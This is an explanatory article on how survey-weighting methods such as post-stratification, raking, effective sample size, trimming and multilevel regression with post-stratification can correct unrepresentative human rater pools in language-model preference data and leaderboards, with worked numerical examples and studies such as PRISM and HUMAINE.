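# Correcting unrepresentative alignment data without collecting more personal data

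## Who supplies alignment data and what a correction would aim at

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in very large collections of text. This makes a model fluent but not necessarily helpful, truthful or safe, so developers train it further on human judgments of its responses. This training is a large part of what they call alignment. Developers also collect human judgments to learn which of several finished models people like best. The people who supply these judgments are raters (also called annotators, labellers or voters), and many are paid online workers. Raters seldom resemble the public that will use the model or live with its effects.

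Pollsters have the same problem, since the people who answer surveys never exactly match the country's population. They usually correct for this afterwards by giving some respondents more weight and others less until the sample matches known population figures. Reweighting alignment data this way needs no new raters, but it does need personal information about the existing ones, and it can only change how much their answers count, not add answers that nobody gave.

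### Preference data and their uses

A preference dataset records which of two or more responses a rater preferred. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), someone asks two models who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the rater prefers that answer. The dataset holds the question, both answers and the choice. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer need not be good, only preferable to the others shown.

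Developers commonly use such records to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that it produces high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If responses A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

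P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))]

Equal scores give A an even chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that to about 73%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. For the language model that best satisfies the penalised objective above, the score of a response equals β × log(new probability / old probability) plus a constant. The model gives the response the old probability before this training and the new one after it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their scores. Developers can therefore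 put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the choices.

A human-preference evaluation uses the same kind of vote to compare models. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, visitors see two models' answers to their question and vote for one or declare a tie. The scores here are for whole models, and a leaderboard ranks the models by score.

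The formula has no term for the rater in any of these uses. Liu and colleagues note that this assumes every rater chooses by the same underlying preferences. When raters disagree along group lines, the fitted scores depend on the make-up of the pool. Suppose that 80% of younger raters prefer response A and only 30% of older ones do. A pool that is 70% young prefers A 65% of the time, and the model learns that A is better. In a population that is 70% old, A would be preferred only 45% of the time, so the model's ranking would be wrong for that population even though no rater made a mistake.

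### Who the raters are

The public knows little about who rates responses for the models most people use, and much of that information is old. *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) reports that 22% of the workers who rated responses for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documentation of six model families, reports that Anthropic's raters in 2022 lived in the United States, and that 68% were White and about 80% were 45 or younger. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) draws on Chalkidis's survey and reports that the major developers virtually stopped describing their raters after 2022.

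The best-documented public case is PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 1,396 of them talked with language models. These participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each was asked to hold six conversations, two on any topic, two on something that touched their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the highest-scoring model.

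PRISM is useful for correction because it links every score, through a pseudonymous number, to a profile of the rater. The profile covers age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Kirk and colleagues also drew a British and an American sample, each with a quota of at least 300 people, to match simplified census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. They corrected part of the skew that remained. Outside those two countries, they set quotas to represent each region of the world about equally. The full dataset still leans White, Western and educated, and all its raters speak English.

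Kirk and colleagues used the two national samples to test how much the choice of raters matters. They let a small group pick its favourite among the 21 models, then measured how well that model suited everybody else. Small groups picked worse models than large ones did. In the American sample, 100 randomly drawn men made a worse choice for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole sample. The choice made by 100 White raters was slightly better for the population on average but worse for people who were not White, so somebody who corrects a dataset has to say whether they care about the average or the minority. No correction would have produced a model that suited everyone, because even the most popular model was the favourite in at most 45% of the American comparisons in which it appeared.

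Few datasets permit this kind of analysis. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 rating tasks in 1,603 papers from the main conferences on language processing. For the years 2022 to 2025, the papers reported raters' ages for 7.3% of tasks, gender for 8.3%, country of origin for 2.9% and political orientation for 0.7%. They reported education for 47%, but the coding rules count education as reported whenever a paper calls its raters experts. These figures may overstate reporting across the field, since the search favoured papers that emphasise their human judgments. Even when a paper summarises its raters' ages, a correction needs the age of the person who made each judgment.

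The main recent addition to preference datasets is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected at Meta and describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Their comparison with older data shows how much the public datasets differ.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Judgments separable by rater | Subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
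| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 169,352 | 115 | No | None |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 473 people (US, UK) |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | 2,215 people (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) |

Zhang and colleagues avoid the word "representative" for their balanced subsets. They use it only for a separate survey of 15,000 people, which the polling firm YouGov matched on education and region as well. This caution is sensible because a sample can be representative only with respect to particular traits. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Outsiders can therefore test corrections on PRISM and a few similar datasets, but only the companies that build leading models could apply those corrections to their own data.

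### Labelling as a kind of survey

Eckman and colleagues argue for borrowing from pollsters because a rater, much like a web survey respondent, reads a prompt and picks from a fixed set of answers. But surveys mostly ask people about themselves and end when the questions run out, whereas a rater judges one similar item after another and often decides when to stop. Pollsters also want to estimate a proportion, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while developers want a model that predicts judgments on cases nobody has rated. So no single item has to match public opinion, but the public's views should have their due share across the whole dataset. Eckman and colleagues expect the analogy to be closest for preference data, because raters give their opinion on which response is better.

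Both activities are open to selection bias, which arises when the people who take part differ from the population in ways related to their answers. Handing out the insurance survey in doctors' waiting rooms would overstate the share of people with insurance, because having insurance makes people more likely to be there. Eckman and colleagues describe the equivalent for raters as a correlation between the tendency to take on the work and the tendency to give a certain judgment. For example, a keen cyclist who resents cars in bike lanes may be more willing than most people to label photographs of parking violations, and more likely to see a violation in them.

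Good evidence shows that raters' traits affect their judgments. Studies cited by Eckman and colleagues found that age and education affect whether people see a Wikipedia comment as an attack, and that conservative raters flag anti-Black language less often. (Only three of the hate-speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) include raters' political leanings, and more than half include no demographic information.) Rating work also clearly attracts people who are not typical of the public. Eckman and colleagues expect, but do not measure, that the same traits influence both who becomes a rater and how they judge in a given dataset. The size of the resulting bias will vary from task to task.

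They see three ways for developers to break the link. Developers could recruit more widely, but many people don't want to label data for AI. They could train raters to judge alike, but this is expensive and removes the variety that an opinion survey is meant to capture. They could also weight the raters they have, but this works only if the recorded traits include those that drive both tendencies. Some online workers also answer demographic questions falsely to protect their privacy.

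### What a correction needs

The target population is the people whose judgments the data should represent. A cell is a group that shares a combination of recorded traits, such as women over 55 with a degree. Every correction method compares the make-up of the raters with that of the target population, by cell or by single trait, and shifts influence from overrepresented groups to underrepresented ones.

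It follows that a correction needs three things:

- The raters' own traits, attached to their judgments.
- Population figures for the same traits, in the same categories. PRISM contains raters' religion, for instance, but the US census asks no question about it, so anyone who wants to weight Americans by religion has to find a good survey instead.
- At least some raters from every group that matters.

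That last requirement becomes hard to meet with only a few variables. PRISM's groupings of age (six bands), gender (three) and ethnicity (six) make 108 cells, so a national sample of 300 people averages fewer than three raters per cell. Adding four levels of education makes 432 cells, more than the number of people in the sample.

### Whose judgments should count

Statistical methods do not determine which population the data should represent. Eckman and colleagues leave open whether it should be the people who regularly use a model or the people whom the model affects. A third option, the adult residents of a country, is convenient because a census provides figures for that group. PRISM's quotas outside Britain and America imply a fourth target, in which regions count about equally regardless of population. Liu and colleagues add that even after the population is chosen, somebody must decide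 whether to estimate the average preference, the preference of each subgroup, or a compromise that protects the worst-off group.

A representative pool is sometimes the wrong aim. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence, and holding authority.

One role for raters is to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to settle themselves. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Weighting these raters to match the census would be pointless, because disagreement with the designers counts as error. Coyne thinks this role suits matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral.

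When raters provide evidence that the designers lack, the right pool depends on the question. Questions about the correct dose of a medicine require expertise, and weighting to the census would make the data worse by taking influence away from pharmacists, who are a tiny fraction of adults. A representative pool is better for learning whether a community finds a word offensive, because the designers need to know the spread of opinion. Harm is a harder case, because Coyne argues that people in different situations notice different harms, so a pool needs diversity more than it needs correct proportions. A group that makes up 1% of the population may know of a danger that nobody else sees, and a weight of 1% would give that knowledge little influence.

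Raters who hold authority decide what the system should do, like a small legislature. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but refusing to say raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Coyne holds that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions.

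Reweighting fits best where raters serve as evidence of what a community thinks. Coyne allows that weighting by group may also be appropriate under the authority role, but that seems more doubtful. Weights can make the demographics of a self-selected crowd of online workers match the census, but they don't give the people left out a chance of being asked, and much of the pool's claim to authority depends on that chance.

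Real preference data blur these roles because a single choice between two responses reflects accuracy, tone and offensiveness together. Coyne recommends collecting judgments on each quality separately. PRISM offers some support for treating them differently. Its raters largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Their scores for whether a model should reflect their values averaged 54 and varied widely. The mix of raters is most likely to change the answer on questions like this one.

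### Too few raters, untypical raters, no raters

Even after the target is settled, the data can misrepresent a group in several ways, which need different remedies. For example, if a sample contains only four Americans over 65 without a degree, weights can raise their share to the right level, but the quirks of four people would then represent millions. More raters from that group would help, and so would a model that uses information from similar groups.

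A sample can include plenty of people from a group, in the right proportion, and still misrepresent the group's views if they all come from the minority who like doing paid tasks online. Weighting can't correct this because it only changes how much the group's answers count. Recruiting more people from the same website would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

People who speak no English could not take part in PRISM, and weighting cannot recover their views because the sample includes none of them. Comparing the sample with census figures for age, gender and ethnicity would not reveal that they were missing.

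## Weighting raters to match a population

Weighting can correct a dataset that includes every group but in the wrong proportions. Each rater gets a weight, and a rater with a weight of 2 counts as much as two raters with a weight of 1. The simplest way to choose the weights is post-stratification, which needs only the number of raters in each cell and each cell's share of the target population.

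### Post-stratification

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare response A with response B once. Most of the raters are young, while the population is split fairly evenly among three age groups.

| Age group | Raters | Share of raters | Share of population | Weight | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 700 | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 70% |
| Middle-aged | 250 | 25% | 35% | 1.4 | 50% |
| Older | 50 | 5% | 35% | 7 | 30% |

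Write S for a group's share of the raters and P for its share of the population. Without weights, the group has a share S of the total influence. Giving each member a weight w changes this to S × w, and the group has its proper influence when S × w = P. So the weight is

w = P / S = population share / sample share

The weighted estimate is the total weight of the raters who prefer A, divided by the total weight of all raters. Since everyone in a group has the same weight, this comes to the same thing as averaging the groups' results by population share:

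- Unweighted: 0.70 × 70% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.05 × 30% = 63%
- Weighted: 0.30 × 70% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.35 × 30% = 49%

Weighting turns A's clear lead into a slight lead for B without changing any rater's vote. The calculation assumes that the 50 older raters answer as other older people would. Statisticians call this assumption ignorable selection, meaning that within a cell, people who took part answer like those who did not.

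### Weighting by the chance of taking part

Post-stratification is a special case of inverse-probability weighting. In a random survey, the pollster knows each person's chance of being selected. A person with a 1 in 100 chance stands for 100 people, so the pollster gives that person a weight of 100. This works because a person with answer y and selection probability π adds y/π to the total when selected and nothing otherwise. Over many repetitions of the survey, that person contributes π × y/π = y on average. Everyone in the population therefore contributes their own answer on average, however unlikely they were to be selected.

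Online raters select themselves, so the analyst has to estimate these probabilities. If the population in the example is one million adults, 700 of 300,000 young people took part, or 1 in 429. The rate was 1 in 1,400 for middle-aged people and 1 in 7,000 for older people. Dividing 429, 1,400 and 7,000 by 1,000, the overall number of adults per rater, gives the same weights as post-stratification.

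Counting people like this stops working when there are many traits, or a trait such as exact age, because most cells then hold very few people, so analysts use a model instead. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure that combines the self-selected sample with a reference sample, which is a random sample of the target population that records the same traits. A model then uses each person's traits to estimate the probability that they came from each sample. The person's weight is the probability of coming from the reference sample divided by the probability of coming from the self-selected one. With a reference sample of 1,000 adults, 350 of them older, the combined file would hold 400 older people, of whom 350 (87.5%) came from the reference sample and 50 (12.5%) were raters. Dividing 87.5% by 12.5% gives a weight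 of 7 again.

In *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples*, Beresovsky, Gershunskaya and Savitsky (2023) explain that the main assumption of such methods, besides ignorable selection, is that everyone in the population has some chance of taking part. They note that this is usually plausible for large demographic groups but becomes less so as the groups get smaller and more detailed.

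### Raking

Post-stratification on several traits needs the population share of every combination, such as people under 45 with a degree. Sometimes only the separate totals for age and education are available, or some combinations contain too few raters to weight sensibly. Raking needs only the separate totals. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the method in 1940, after working on how to make a table of sample counts agree with known population totals. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Deming, W. Edwards* describes this problem as crucial for the US Census Bureau.

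Take 100 raters, of whom 70 are under 45 and 50 have a degree. In the population, 50% are under 45 and 30% have a degree. Raking corrects one trait at a time:

1. Adjust for age. Multiply the weight of everyone under 45 by 50/70 and the weight of everyone else by 50/30.
2. Adjust for education. The first step has left graduates with 45.2% of the weight, so multiply their weights by 30/45.2 and everyone else's by 70/54.8.
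3. This second step has disturbed the age totals, so go back to age, then to education again, until both are close enough to their targets.

The table shows the total weight in each cell after each adjustment.

| | Under 45, degree | Under 45, no degree | 45 and over, degree | 45 and over, no degree | All under 45 | All with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
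| Age | 28.6 | 21.4 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50 | 45.2 |
| Education | 18.9 | 27.4 | 11.1 | 42.6 | 46.3 | 30 |
| Age | 20.4 | 29.6 | 10.3 | 39.7 | 50 | 30.7 |
| Education | 20.0 | 29.9 | 10.0 | 40.1 | 49.8 | 30 |
| Final values | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 30 |

The corrections shrink quickly. Fienberg's *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* gives a simple proof that the procedure converges. Dividing each final value by the number of raters in its cell gives weights of 0.5, 1, 1 and 2.

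In *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, Soler used this procedure on a large American election survey. Men made up 53% of the blood donors in the survey but 46% of actual donors, so the first adjustment multiplied the men's weights by 46/53, or 0.87. Soler repeated the cycle until every proportion was within 0.2% of its target. The small table above would meet that standard after four adjustments. The survey already had weights that matched it to the adult population, but those did not make every subgroup representative. When Soler weighted the federal employees in the survey to match the known make-up of the federal workforce, the Democratic share of their presidential vote rose from 48% to 57%. A preference dataset that matches a country's adults could likewise be unrepresentative of chatbot users, if they are the target population.

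Raking can match every total and still get the combinations wrong, because it keeps the association between age and education found among the raters. A population could have the same totals as the table's last row, but with 45% of people aged 45 or over without a degree and 5% that age with one. Raking would still give the first group 40%. This does no harm if age and education affect people's votes separately, but it leaves an error if older people without degrees have distinctive views. The usual remedy is to add the combination of age and education as another target, where the population figures exist.

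### What unequal weights cost

In the three-age-group example, weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on the 50 older raters, who have 35% of the influence. If three of them had voted differently, the result would have moved by about two percentage points, whereas three young raters would have moved it by about a tenth of a point.

The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for effective sample size puts a number on this:

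effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

If each answer has variance σ², the weighted average of a sample has variance σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)², and an ordinary average of m answers has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives Kish's formula.

In the example, the weights add up to 700 × 0.43 + 250 × 1.4 + 50 × 7 = 1,000 (using the unrounded 0.4286). Their squares add up to about 3,069 (129 + 490 + 2,450), and the 50 older raters account for four-fifths of that. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 3,069, or about 326, which means the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 326 equally weighted raters. The margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to more than 5. The weighted result of 49% is therefore too close to 50% to show that the population prefers B, though it does show that the raw lead for A came from the make-up of the pool.

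Losses like this are normal in practice. In *The Utility of a Random Forest Propensity Adjustment*, Jackson, Hasanbasri and colleagues (2022) raked a poll of 2,512 people about newspaper reading, which left the equivalent of 1,528 people. Adding an inverse-probability step before the raking lowered this to 1,134.

Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same effective sample size for every question in a survey. This is convenient but can mislead, because the formula assumes that answers vary as much within a group as they do overall. In the example they vary a little less within groups, because people of similar age agree more, and working out the variance group by group gives an effective sample size of about 376. Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, report a much larger discrepancy for a sample of 50 American mental health organisations,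 in which those with more beds were more likely to be selected. Kish's formula implies that this design multiplies the variance by 6.3 compared with simple random sampling. A formula that allows for the link between beds and spending gives 0.71, so the design was better than simple random sampling for estimating total spending.

As Kawano and colleagues point out, the formula measures the precision lost to unequal weights, but not any selection bias that remains after weighting.

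### Trimming large weights

If a few weights are too large, an analyst can cap them, which is called trimming. The estimate then depends less on a few people, but the groups no longer have their correct shares, so some of the original bias returns. Below, the analyst caps the older raters' weight of 7 in the three-age-group example.

| Largest weight allowed | Older raters' share of influence | Estimate for A | Effective sample size |
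|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 35% | 49% | 326 |
| 5 | 28% | 51% | 433 |
| 3 | 19% | 54% | 599 |
| 1 for everyone (no weighting) | 5% | 63% | 1,000 |

Whether trimming helps depends on the number of raters. The typical error, which combines bias and random error (as a root mean square, using Kish's formula for the random part), is 2.8 points without trimming and 3.2 points with a limit of 5, so trimming increases the error. With 100 raters in the same proportions, only five would be older, and the typical error would be 8.8 points without trimming and 7.9 with the limit. Trimming helps in this case because random error matters far more than the two points of bias. However, an analyst with real data doesn't know the bias and has to guess.

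Raking can produce very large weights. In a survey about changing names at marriage, discussed in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026), raking moved the main estimate from 0.46 to 0.26, but many weights exceeded 30. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which uses a model to share information between cells, gave an estimate of 0.29. The raked estimate's standard deviation was about 30% larger than that of the MRP estimate. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025), in *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, note that extreme weights are a known weakness of raking and that a standard software package for it includes trimming. Soler limited weights to five times the average. In the example, that limit would correspond to the second row of the table, where A is ahead again.

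### Why the traits must relate to both participation and answers

Weighting changes an estimate by an amount that is easy to write down. For each group, take the difference between its share of the raters and its share of the population, and multiply it by the group's average answer. The sum over all groups is the gap between the unweighted and the weighted result:

unweighted − weighted = sum of (S − P) × group average

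For the three age groups, this is 0.40 × 70% − 0.10 × 50% − 0.30 × 30%, or 14 percentage points, the difference between 63% and 49%.

The gap is zero if the trait is unrelated to either taking part or the answers. In the first case, S equals P in every group. In the second, every group has the same average, so the differences between S and P cancel because they add up to zero. Suppose 60% of every age group preferred A. The weighted and unweighted results would both be 60%, and weighting would only reduce the effective sample from 1,000 raters to 326. If the raters are also unrepresentative in some other way, weighting by age will not correct that bias.

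Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, worked out the consequences for both bias and variance.

| | Trait unrelated to answers | Trait related to answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Trait unrelated to taking part** | No effect | Variance falls |
| **Trait related to taking part** | Variance rises, bias stays | Bias falls, variance tends to fall |

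Weighting can reduce variance because even a random sample contains, by chance, too many people from some groups, and weighting corrects these chance imbalances. This helps only if the trait predicts answers well. In the three-age-group example, variance rises because the weights are very unequal and people of the same age still disagree a lot. This will be common with votes between two responses, because members' votes vary little only when a group is nearly unanimous.

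Little and Vartivarian conclude that an analyst should look first for traits that predict the answers, and then for traits that predict who takes part. One set of weights may therefore not suit every use of a dataset, because the traits that predict judgments of political answers may not be those that predict judgments of medical advice. They also warn that weighting can move an estimate further from the truth even when the trait is related to both the answers and who takes part. This can happen when two biases partly cancel out and weighting corrects only one of them.

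### Choice of traits against choice of method

The best-known test of these ideas on people who sign up for surveys online comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) adjusted more than 30,000 interviews from three commercial suppliers and compared the results with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys, on matters such as voting, health insurance and household size. They tried raking, inverse-probability weighting, matching and combinations of the three. Matching pairs each person in a representative sample with the most similar respondent and discards the remaining respondents.

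Each method ran once with basic demographics (age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region) and once with four political traits added: party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian. Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. With samples of 8,000 people it fell as follows:

| Method | Demographics only | Demographics and political traits |
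|---|---|---|
| Raking | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching | 7.5 | 6.0 |

Adding the four political traits reduced the bias by about 1.4 points, whereas no method beat raking by more than 0.3. Even the best combination of traits and method left about 70% of the original bias. Larger samples hardly reduced it. With raking on the full set of traits, the bias stayed at 6.3 points when the sample grew from 2,000 to 8,000 people, although the average margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5.

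The added traits helped most when they were clearly related to the question. Estimates of political engagement, such as the share of people who voted, were off by 22.3 points before weighting. Weighting on demographics with the most elaborate combination of methods reduced this error by 2.9 points, and adding the political traits reduced it by another 8.8. Estimates about family life barely changed.

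Estimates about money got worse, as expected from Little and Vartivarian's warning. The respondents were poorer than the public but better educated. Weighting by education gave more influence to people with less schooling, who tend to have lower incomes, so the sample looked poorer still. Mercer and colleagues suggest also weighting by a more direct measure of people's economic situation.

Other studies mostly agree that the traits matter more. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, a 2026 paper on artificial survey profiles, cites a 2014 Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced the bias. Jackson and colleagues found that their inverse-probability step brought estimates of newspaper reading much closer to those from a random sample. They attribute this to the wider range of traits in that step,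 which included newspaper reading itself.

Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) report a more encouraging result in *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*. They asked 949 Twitter users and a random sample of about 2,000 people the same questions. The Twitter users were younger, better educated and more liberal. After inverse-probability weighting on demographics, ideology, and technological and psychological traits, the two samples agreed on 25 of 27 political attitudes. The benchmark was another survey, so any error common to both would have gone unnoticed. Still, the study covers opinions, which are closer to preference data than facts about voting or income are.

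Preference datasets rarely offer such a choice of traits, and the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers hardly ever report raters' politics. Nobody has shown that politics is the trait that matters most for judging chatbots, and for many prompts it probably isn't. How often someone uses AI, or how much they trust it, may matter more. But the polling results give little reason to expect that weighting by age, gender and ethnicity alone will remove most of the bias, or that a more sophisticated method will make up for the missing traits.

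Careless or false answers also limit how much weighting can help. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples with three randomly recruited panels in 2021, weighting all six in the same way. The average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the panels. Much of the difference seemed to come from people who answered "Yes" to almost anything. Among respondents aged 18 to 29, 15% of those in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the panels. Sen and Lahiri (2024), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, applied inverse-probability weighting to the same opt-in data, and large errors remained for young adults. They argue that false answers need a separate correction because weighting methods treat every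 answer as accurate.

Weighting can even magnify the problem. Suppose that five of the 50 older raters in the example are inattentive and always choose the first response on the screen, which is always A. Support for A among older raters then rises from 30% to 37%. This would raise A's unweighted result by only about a third of a point, but its weighted result would rise from 49% to just over 51%, making A the winner.

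## Estimating small groups with a model before weighting

Post-stratification uses each cell's average unadjusted, even when it comes from only a handful of raters, as often happens when cells are defined by several traits. Before weighting, multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) uses a model to estimate each cell's answer from the raters in that cell and, where they are few, from raters in similar cells. Political scientists often use MRP to estimate opinion in a single US state from national polls.

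### The steps of MRP

Kennedy and Gelman, in *Know your population and know your model*, explain the method to psychologists, whose subjects are often students or online workers. For preference data, their procedure would run as follows:

1. Record each rater's traits along with their choices.
2. Find out how many people in the target population belong to each cell.
3. Fit a multilevel model that predicts a rater's choice from the rater's traits.
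4. Use the model to predict the share of every cell that prefers response A.
5. Average these predictions, counting each cell by its population.

If a cell contains N people and the model predicts a share θ for it, the last step is

population estimate = sum of (N × θ) / sum of N

This is ordinary post-stratification, except that predictions take the place of raw averages.

The multilevel model gives each group, such as each age band, its own effect. It assumes that these effects vary around a common average and estimates from the data how much they vary. Kennedy and Gelman illustrate this with school test scores. To predict scores at one school, an analyst could use that school's students alone (no pooling) or give every school the overall average (full pooling). A multilevel model's estimate falls between these two (partial pooling). It is closer to the overall average when schools differ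 little or the school has few students.

They also try the method on invented data, where the right answer is known. An unrepresentative sample of 300 students had an average maths anxiety of 28.4 on a scale from 10 to 50. MRP on gender and field of study put the average for the whole university at 25.9, and the true figure was 26.7. The correction roughly halved the error but overshot. It slightly increased the error on a second question, how far a course would reduce anxiety. The sample gave a reduction of 3.4 points and MRP gave 4.7, while the true figure was 4.0.

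### How partial pooling works

In the simplest case, the only information about a cell is its own raters' average and the overall average. Partial pooling combines the two:

cell estimate = (n/σ² × cell average + 1/τ² × overall average) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here n is the number of raters in the cell, σ² is the variance of answers within a cell, and τ² is the variance of the true averages between cells. Each average counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The cell's average of n answers has variance σ²/n, so its precision is n/σ². The overall average, used as an estimate of the cell's true average, has variance τ², so its precision is 1/τ².

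Suppose that a cell has five raters, of whom one (20%) prefers A, and that the overall average is 60%. Let the variance be 0.24 within cells and 0.02 between them. The two precisions are then 5/0.24 = 20.8 and 1/0.02 = 50, and the estimate is

(20.8 × 20% + 50 × 60%) / 70.8 = 48%

The cell's own raters supply 29% of the estimate and the overall average supplies the rest. The balance shifts as the cell grows:

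| Raters in the cell | Share of the estimate from the cell's own average | Estimate when 20% of them prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 48% |
| 12 | 50% | 40% |
| 50 | 81% | 28% |
| 500 | 98% | 21% |

A cell with no raters gets the overall 60%, since there is nothing else to go on.

Pooling helps because the average of five raters typically misses the cell's true value by 22 percentage points. The overall average typically misses by 14 points, and the combination of the two by 12. A full MRP model does better still if the traits it uses are informative, because it pulls the estimate for a small cell towards the value that the cell's traits predict. If older people and people without degrees both tend to prefer B, the model pulls the estimate for a small cell of older people without degrees towards a figure well below 60%.

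The estimates are less accurate for groups that really are different. If members of the five-rater cell truly prefer A only 20% of the time, the formula will still give about 48% on average, which is 28 points too high. The model assumes that such a distinctive cell is very unlikely, which is usually correct. The error has little effect on the population average if the group is small, but it is a significant problem for a developer who wants to know what that minority thinks, because the estimate is pulled towards the majority view.

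### HUMAINE, a leaderboard with a population model

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, apply this idea to a leaderboard called HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK through Prolific, the company that also supplied PRISM's raters. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models, shown side by side. After at least three exchanges, the participant compared the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety, then chose an overall winner, with ties allowed on every question. The study produced 119,890 judgments of 28 models.

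The recruiters aimed for similar numbers of people in 22 strata, each defined by a single trait within a country. Each country has three age bands, four ethnic groups, and either three political groups (US) or five (UK). A person usually belongs to three strata, one for each trait. Combining the three traits within each country would give 96 cells.

The statistical model extends Bradley-Terry to allow for ties and for differences between raters. Each language model has a baseline skill θ, plus an adjustment for every group. For a given rater, the advantage of model A over model B is

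η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

where u_A adds up model A's adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

- A wins: e^η / Z
- Tie: ν / Z
- B wins: e^(−η) / Z

with Z = e^η + ν + e^(−η), so that they add up to 1. The number ν controls how common ties are. For two equally good models η is zero and the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν), so a tie rate of 10% corresponds to a ν of about 0.22.

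The model partially pools the adjustments within each characteristic. All the age adjustments share a scale that the model estimates from the data, as do those for ethnicity and those for politics. If age makes little difference to people's choices, the estimated scale is small and pulls every age adjustment towards zero.

The final step averages the adjustments by population share:

population skill = θ + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment) / √3

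Suppose a language model has age adjustments of +0.3 among young people, 0 among middle-aged people and −0.3 among older people. In the three-age-group example from the previous section, its average adjustment would be +0.195 with the raters' shares (70%, 25% and 5%) and −0.015 with the population's (30%, 35% and 35%). The formula would remove the advantage the model got from a mostly young pool of raters.

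Because the adjustments add up, the formula needs only the separate shares for each trait and no table of combinations. Averaging the skills this way is a shortcut, since standard MRP would calculate the probability of winning in each cell and average those probabilities. The two methods give nearly the same result when the adjustments are small. If η is 0.2 in one half of the population and −0.1 in the other, both give A about 52% of the decisive votes. With values of 2 and −1, averaging the probabilities gives 55%, while averaging the skills gives 73%.

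Petrova and colleagues describe the shares as census data, but neither country's census asks about party support. The political shares must come from another source, which they do not name.

### What HUMAINE found

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below the top few places, many models were too close to tell apart.

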